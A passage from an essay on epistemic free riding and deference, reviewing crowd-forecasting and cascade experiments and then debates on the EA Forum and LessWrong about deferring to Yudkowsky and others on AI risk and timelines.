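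Whether group 2 did worse depends on how the group is scored. Dunn (2021), in *Group epistemic value*, distinguishes combining the members' beliefs and scoring the result from scoring each member and combining the scores. The first method favours group 1, and the second favours group 2. Dunn thinks the second is the better way to judge a practice meant to spread true beliefs through a population. It is better for nine animals out of ten to believe a warning call about a real predator than for eight to believe it, although the majority is right either way. By that standard, the open version of Estimize was better, even though it gave a less accurate consensus to anyone who relied on it.

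Seeing others' answers can make groups less accurate outside finance too. For *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on subjects ranging from the age of buildings to dog breeds. A crowd whose members saw the consensus so far before answering did worse than one whose members saw no other answers. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident participants, made no clear difference. A running consensus may do more harm because it looks like the answer, whereas three strangers' guesses still leave something to work out. The design can't show whether participants overrode their own judgment or never formed one.

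Seeing other people's guesses can also make a group more accurate, depending on which guesses are shown. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment by King and colleagues in which people guessed the number of sweets. Seeing the previous guess or the average guess led people to overestimate, but seeing the best guess so far brought the crowd close to the truth. Outside a laboratory, however, a group seldom knows which guess is best.

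### Leaving the exploring to others

Estimize users who looked at others' forecasts still entered their own, and in the pilot they had clearly made a judgment before they revised it. Studying whether people skip inquiry requires a different experiment, in which evidence is costly and a person can wait for someone else to gather it.

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, based an experiment on the kind of bandit problem that Kummerfeld and Zollman used to model risky research. Participants in groups of two or three chose, second by second, between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that might be better or worse. Testing the risky option meant giving up the safe payoff, and everyone saw what the others chose and earned.

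An example with invented numbers shows the temptation to free ride. Two people each choose twice between a safe option that pays 10 and a risky one that pays 20 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A single trial of the risky option shows both people whether it is good. If the chance that it is good is 0.4, a person on her own should try it. She expects 8 from the trial and 14 from the second round, when she will know which option to use, for a total of 22, compared with 20 from playing safe twice. But if her partner tries it, she can play safe first and expect 24. Each therefore prefers that the other try it, but would try it herself if the other did not. If the chance is only 0.3, a person who tries it expects a total of 19, so neither does, even though one trial would raise their expected joint earnings from 40 to 42.

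People in earlier experiments often explored too little even when they were alone, so exploring too little in a group does not by itself prove free riding. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared two conditions. In one, participants knew that the risky option was equally good for everyone in the group, so they could learn from each other's results. In the other, chance decided the option's quality separately for each person, so a partner's results were useless.

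Participants who could learn from each other explored less. The difference was significant where theory predicts free riding, when the risky option has become doubtful but the group would still gain from testing it. These participants also switched between options more often and spent more time with exactly one person using the risky option, whom Hoelzemann and Klein call a lonely pioneer. The pattern resembles the theoretical solutions in which players take turns exploring and free riding, rather than the best solution available to self-interested players, in which everyone explores for as long as they would alone.

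The groups nevertheless earned more when their members could learn from each other. Free riding reduced the benefit of sharing results but did not eliminate it, so a group that does too little research may still do better than the same people working alone. The differences in behaviour tended to be larger in pairs than in groups of three, although we would expect the opposite if free riding simply grew with the number of people available to do the work.

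### People who trust themselves too much

Economists have run experiments with the urn game behind the theory of cascades since Anderson and Holt's 1997 study, which largely confirmed the theory. But later experiments found that people copy others less than is in their own interest.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and examined the situations in which participants would have done better to follow others than their own private signal, such as a ball they had drawn. Most of the time, they stuck with their own signal. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

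Weizsäcker's figures probably exaggerate how stubbornly people stick to their own signals. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, point out that he estimated the reliability of the private signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it in advance and told the participants. They repeated the analysis with the true values on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the experiments Weizsäcker had used. People followed the others in 60 per cent of the cases where they should have, against Weizsäcker's 44 per cent. When they should have trusted their own signal, they did so 92 per cent of the time. The mistakes cost participants little. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have trusted their own signal.

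So people still followed their own signal in 40 per cent of the cases where doing so was against their interest, and those who came after them could benefit. If the jurors of competence 0.6 from the voting model stick to their own judgment 40 per cent of the time when a lead of two contradicts it, another vote for the leading side has a conditional support of 0.10, compared with zero in a pure cascade. A vote against the lead has 0.41, the same as an honest vote, because only a juror who privately disagrees would cast it.

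Observers gain from this only if they interpret the votes correctly, and they don't seem to. In the experiment in *Fragility of information cascades*, participants who had seen five or more identical guesses guessed differently 15 per cent of the time. But they also grew more confident in the favoured answer with each further guess, although in theory the later guesses in a cascade add no information.

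Participants also bought too much information in Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, which charged them a small fee for a private signal. In theory, only the first person should pay, as in the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues. Participants seemed to overestimate how often the people before them had made mistakes.

This is the opposite of what Hoelzemann and Klein found, most likely because participants in the two experiments saw different information. Kübler and Weizsäcker's participants saw only others' choices, so copying meant trusting a stranger's reasoning. Participants in the bandit experiment saw the actual payoffs, which are just as informative whoever obtained them. If this explanation is right, people are more willing to free ride on other people's data than on their conclusions. Fees matter too, and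 results with a small fee are weak evidence about inquiry that takes months.

However, people who don't follow others are not necessarily good sources. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, modelled people who gather evidence privately and decide once they feel sure enough. Each decision can set off a wave of others. Unlike in a simple cascade, the majority became more accurate as groups grew, but the accuracy of individual members peaked at a limited group size. Members who were still undecided after the waves later chose less accurately than the rest, and this gap widened in larger groups. Many of them had presumably drawn misleading evidence, so the others' decisions did not convince them.

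### Holding an opinion through a debate

In all these experiments, a person's forecast or guess contains most of what they can contribute. Committees and research groups also need their members' reasons, so deferring to others early may do more harm there. Dunn argues in *Epistemic Free Riding* that groups often face cases in which each member is most accurate believing one thing, but the group does worse if everyone believes this way.

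Talbot (2018) sets out Dunn's argument in a review of *Epistemic Consequentialism*, the collection in which Dunn's essay appeared. According to the research Dunn draws on, groups reach better conclusions when their members keep their initial opinions and argue before making up their minds. But each member's own beliefs will be more accurate over the long run if she lowers her confidence before the debate begins, lets the others argue, and adopts whatever conclusion they reach. If all the members do this, the debate will be poor and there will be no good conclusion to adopt.

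Debate lets a group pool information that its members hold separately. For example, three people might have to choose between Adams and Baker. All three know Baker's four strengths. Adams has six, but each person knows a different two. Each therefore prefers Baker, who wins a secret ballot unanimously. Adams, the better candidate, wins only if the three share what they know, and they have little reason to do that once they find that they agree.

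Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision of this kind, with four candidates. Groups whose members all favoured the same inferior candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one, and disagreement before the discussion improved the decisions. This supports Dunn's argument about the group, but the experiment did not test whether individual members would have been more accurate over many such decisions if they had given way at the start.

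Sylvan writes in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* that Dunn thinks List and Pettit failed to find realistic cases of free riding. That seems too harsh, given how closely Estimize resembled their sequential vote. But Dunn's cases limit one of List and Pettit's remedies, having jurors announce their private judgments before they defer. In a hidden profile, if three members announce that they favor Baker, the others learn nothing about Adams, so the members would have to share their reasons as well.

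## Deference to leading figures in the AI-risk community

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. LessWrong is a related site about reasoning and AI that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Both sites host a technical debate about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Newcomers encounter this debate long before they can judge the arguments, and a few people there have thought about the question for decades, so many newcomers start by deferring to them.

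Members of both sites have argued for years about whether this is healthy.

### Reasons to defer and reasons not to

The case for deferring is that somebody else is better placed to answer almost any question. A student choosing between careers in AI policy and pandemic prevention needs an estimate of the risks now, and a few weeks of reading won't give her a better one than a specialist's. Beginners in any field also learn faster if they provisionally assume their teachers are right, as long as they stay curious about why.

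People can carry out a leader's plan without adopting the leader's beliefs. A large project needs people who will follow the plan even if they would have chosen a different one. Defenders of deference on the EA Forum add that a community too embarrassed to ask for this openly will tend to pressure people to share the leader's beliefs, and will then lose their independent judgment.

Trusting one's own community over outsiders is harder to justify. Insiders often dismiss sceptics for not having studied the arguments, but the followers of every religion know its arguments better than outsiders do. A sceptic who knows that clever people have spent decades on a question, and still finds their conclusion incredible, also provides some evidence.

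A better justification is that insiders may know how a belief arose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts some risk at 40 per cent. If she put it at 40 per cent before studying it, her research hasn't changed her estimate and gives others no reason to change theirs. If she started at 10 per cent, her research has multiplied the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3, and a friend who trusts her work and started at 5 per cent should move to 24 per cent. Outsiders who hear only the final 40 per cent can't tell the two cases apart. By this reasoning, people should move towards their community's unusual beliefs when research produced them, and away from them when the community already held them before doing the research.

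Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work for an institute that Yudkowsky founded, set out the case against deferring in 2022. People who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detailed reasons behind it, so they can't revise it properly when the evidence changes. People who expect to defer anyway have less reason to look for information, so less of it reaches the group. Others count the same evidence several times. Everyone makes the same mistakes and leaves the same possibilities unexplored. All of this gets worse if people choose whom to follow by seeing whom others follow, and on Estimize, at least, influence did not predict accuracy.

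One reader strongly agreed, calling deference "obviously parasitic, a sort of dreadful tragedy of the commons of the mind". The reader imagined a forecasting tournament in which nearly everyone copies the person who looked best at the beginning. Benson-Tilsen replied that most of what people do is deferring, and appropriately so, because the world is too complicated for anyone to work most of it out alone. He wanted to know which cases of deference are harmful, but he agreed that "defer less" is good advice for effective altruists, whom he considers especially deferential.

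### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. In June of that year, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits per cent. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky himself had often warned against too much deference.

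Garfinkel's evidence was a list of past claims that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

| Date | What Yudkowsky held | Garfinkel's verdict in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that transforms the world | Overconfident and probably wrong |
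| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | They had important gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about coherent preferences strongly support the case for AI risk | They say little or nothing about how AI will behave |

He added a sixth complaint, that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the early misses into account when making later forecasts.

Several respondents objected to the choice of examples. They pointed out that the two clear misses date from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, that he had long since disowned what he wrote then, and that his team had called the 2001 date only a guess. They argued that two mistakes from one early period can't establish a pattern for a whole career. Garfinkel answered that few people of twenty found an organisation because they believe a new technology will soon kill everyone, and that this belief closely resembled the one Yudkowsky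 held in 2022. Old forecasts are also more practical to use because nobody yet knows how the recent ones will turn out.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a more serious problem. Only people who make big claims early can accumulate a record like this, and he called a mixed one "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Marking people down for a mixed record rewards those who say little and those who blend their own view with everyone else's before they speak. If others then defer to people who have blended their views, they are deferring to people who have already deferred, which hides the original judgments.

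Garfinkel had called the examples cherry-picked in the post itself. In a follow-up comment, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier and had come away thinking that some dramatic and confident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had then written down the first examples that came to mind. He admitted that the post did too little to support its conclusion about how much to defer, and said he might drop the example about coherent preferences.

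Garfinkel says he kept encountering the belief that Yudkowsky's forecasting record is exceptionally good, and a sample collected like this is useful evidence against it. But the sample isn't enough for a newcomer to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky, because that also depends on his successes and on what the same kind of search would find about everyone else.

Ngo also doubted that the exact weight matters much. In his view, deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and a probability twice as high as it should be will rarely change a decision about a grant. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, disagreed, using the example of work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to destroy humanity, a figure he had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, then such work matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk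 from AI is 50 per cent, it matters in one out of two, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Even with 95 per cent in place of 99.99, the difference would be a factor of ten.

Ngo answered that people should choose a few coherent outlooks, give each a share of their resources, and use that share as someone with that outlook would, instead of applying someone else's probability estimate to each decision separately. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that cutting one outlook's share from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves a fifth of the resources. Neither stressed that the scheme also limits the damage if the most trusted person is wrong, because it keeps several approaches going at once, as Kitcher's best division of researchers does.

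The same discussion raises a puzzle about conditional support. One commenter proposed counting Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a second very capable person who had reached Yudkowsky's conclusions. Another replied that nobody was likely to become director of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, without agreeing with him. Soares may have reached those conclusions independently, but his agreement adds little evidence for them if the job would have gone to someone who agreed anyway. The first commenter answered that Soares counted as a talented researcher whatever his job. That is fair, but then talented researchers who disagreed with Yudkowsky, such as Paul Christiano, count too.

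### The 2025 exchange

Three years later, Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025). He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but thinks that deferring to him did harm. In his view, the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", his term for convincing everyone not to build AGI. He blames no single person for this, since many people made the same mistake by deferring to the same source.

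He includes himself. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would have explained at length how it might help to control advanced AI. He now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The long explanation was also true, but it made one man's strategy sound like a conclusion that many people had reached independently.

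Benson-Tilsen writes that people can keep deferring but should say when they do it. Listeners could then examine what Yudkowsky thinks, and check whether he really thinks it, instead of "taking potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze". Benson-Tilsen makes the same complaint about forecasts. In November 2025, he wrote that most of the effort to reduce extinction risk assumed AGI was less than a decade away. He thought this consensus was somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed.

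Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought that the praise of Yudkowsky missed the point. He listed five strategic mistakes:

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race.
- He thought that a small team could win such a race while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected progress too soon on very hard problems, including decision theory.
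- He wrote with great confidence and did not explicitly push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected others.

Dai's best point is that he had argued against these positions at the time, so people could have seen the errors, if they were errors, without hindsight. People who were going to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied the strategic questions first. Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his thinking, and he had no earlier work to build on, whereas his followers had his writing. Dai suggested that they had mistaken Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the background to a strategy for skill at choosing one, and so trusted his choices too much.

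Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could occupy a whole career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. Since nobody can avoid deferring, people can only choose which borrowed opinions to replace first. Between about 2016 and 2019, he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. His strongest point is that his argument holds even if Yudkowsky was the best strategist available, because a community that copies its best member has only one strategy and fails as a whole when he is wrong.

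The two were partly talking past each other, as Dai acknowledged. Dai is more convincing about professionals. Someone a field pays to think about a problem is close to the expert who, on Dellsén's view, owes others her own judgment, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that being paid increased his obligation not to defer. Benson-Tilsen is more convincing about beginners, and about donors who have to act before they can become experts.

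The failure Dai describes also differs from an information cascade, because he made his objections in public posts and comments. If he is right, the community already had the judgments it needed but gave them too little weight.

Neither of them shows that deference led the field to invest too much in technical work. Benson-Tilsen offers that claim as an impression. People who like mathematics might have chosen technical research anyway, and campaigning against AGI may have looked hopeless in 2016 to someone judging independently.

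### Whom people say they follow

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported survey answers collected in October 2022 from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. They were asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive.

Respondents most often named their own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving more points to a first choice than to a third changed the order a little but did not change the overall pattern.

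*Deference on AI timelines* groups Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so three of the five most popular authorities are not fully independent sources. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular authorities were deferring to the popular ones.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the forums' users. The survey didn't measure how much weight people gave to each authority. There is also no clear line between deferring to an argument and having examined it, and respondents probably drew it in different places. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves, and wondered whether people with their own views were more eager to take part because having them is "cool". A commenter added that even in an anonymous survey, people may not like admitting to themselves that they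 have no view, and suggested reading the results as whom people claim to defer to.

The 2022 list does not show whether the people at the top made good forecasts. In late 2026, forecasters still disagree widely about when very advanced AI will arrive.

The survey and the forum posts show that people in this community defer, and to whom they defer most often. They don't show how accurate the community would have been if its members had deferred less. An experiment like the one on Estimize is impossible here, because there is no second AI-risk community that developed without Yudkowsky to compare this one with, and the most important forecasts concern events that will happen at most once.

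A person's influence is hard to separate from that of his arguments. Garfinkel took the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement as a sign of deference, because the announcement contained no substantial new arguments. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before. Another doubted that many readers had finished reading them.

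### What saying so would change

Benson-Tilsen's remedy had a precedent on the same forums. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post from October 2022, advises people without views of their own to say whom they are following and how, rather than just saying "median 2040", and to ask others how they arrived at their figures. One of its sample answers is for people who have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. Benson-Tilsen was asking for much the same thing three years later, which suggests that the habit had not caught on.

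The voting model gives a rough idea of how much independent judgment could add. Suppose ten people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each has a 0.6 chance of judging correctly, and both answers were equally likely to begin with. If all ten judged independently, each judgment multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5, so the combined odds are about 58 to 1. If eight of them copied one of the other two, only two judgments count, and the odds are 2.25 to 1.

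Unanimity among ten people suggests that most of them are copying. If each is right 60% of the time, ten independent people would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, but if only two judged independently and the rest copied them, all ten would agree 52% of the time. Copying is harder to detect in a divided group, where knowing who copied whom can reverse the conclusion. Suppose eight people expect AGI soon and two don't. Counted as ten independent judgments, they give odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of soon. If seven of the eight copied the other one, there are only three independent judgments, two of them against, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 against.

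Disclosure helps listeners discount copied judgments, but it can recover independent judgments only from people who formed them. Those who formed a judgment and then set it aside can report both, for example by saying that they would have guessed 2060 but moved to 2040 out of respect for Cotra. If all eight people in the first example had reported their own judgments this way and those had agreed too, the odds really would be 58 to 1. Those who never looked into the question can only say so, which leaves the group with two judgments until somebody looks into it.

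People also have to know that they are deferring. Someone who read a persuasive report three years ago may now remember its conclusion as her own. If her friends learned it from her, their agreement may look like independent confirmation. Admitting that a view is borrowed also lowers a person's status somewhat in a community that admires independent thinkers.

Benson-Tilsen's original complaint was that people were spread over too few kinds of work, and disclosure also does not fix that. A researcher who says that he studies decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky does is still studying decision theory. Benson-Tilsen's other suggestion addresses the problem more directly. He wishes the community had been more open to approaches that its members did not want to pursue, would not have been good at, or did not know how to evaluate. Donors could fund such approaches without first deciding whether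 Yudkowsky was right.
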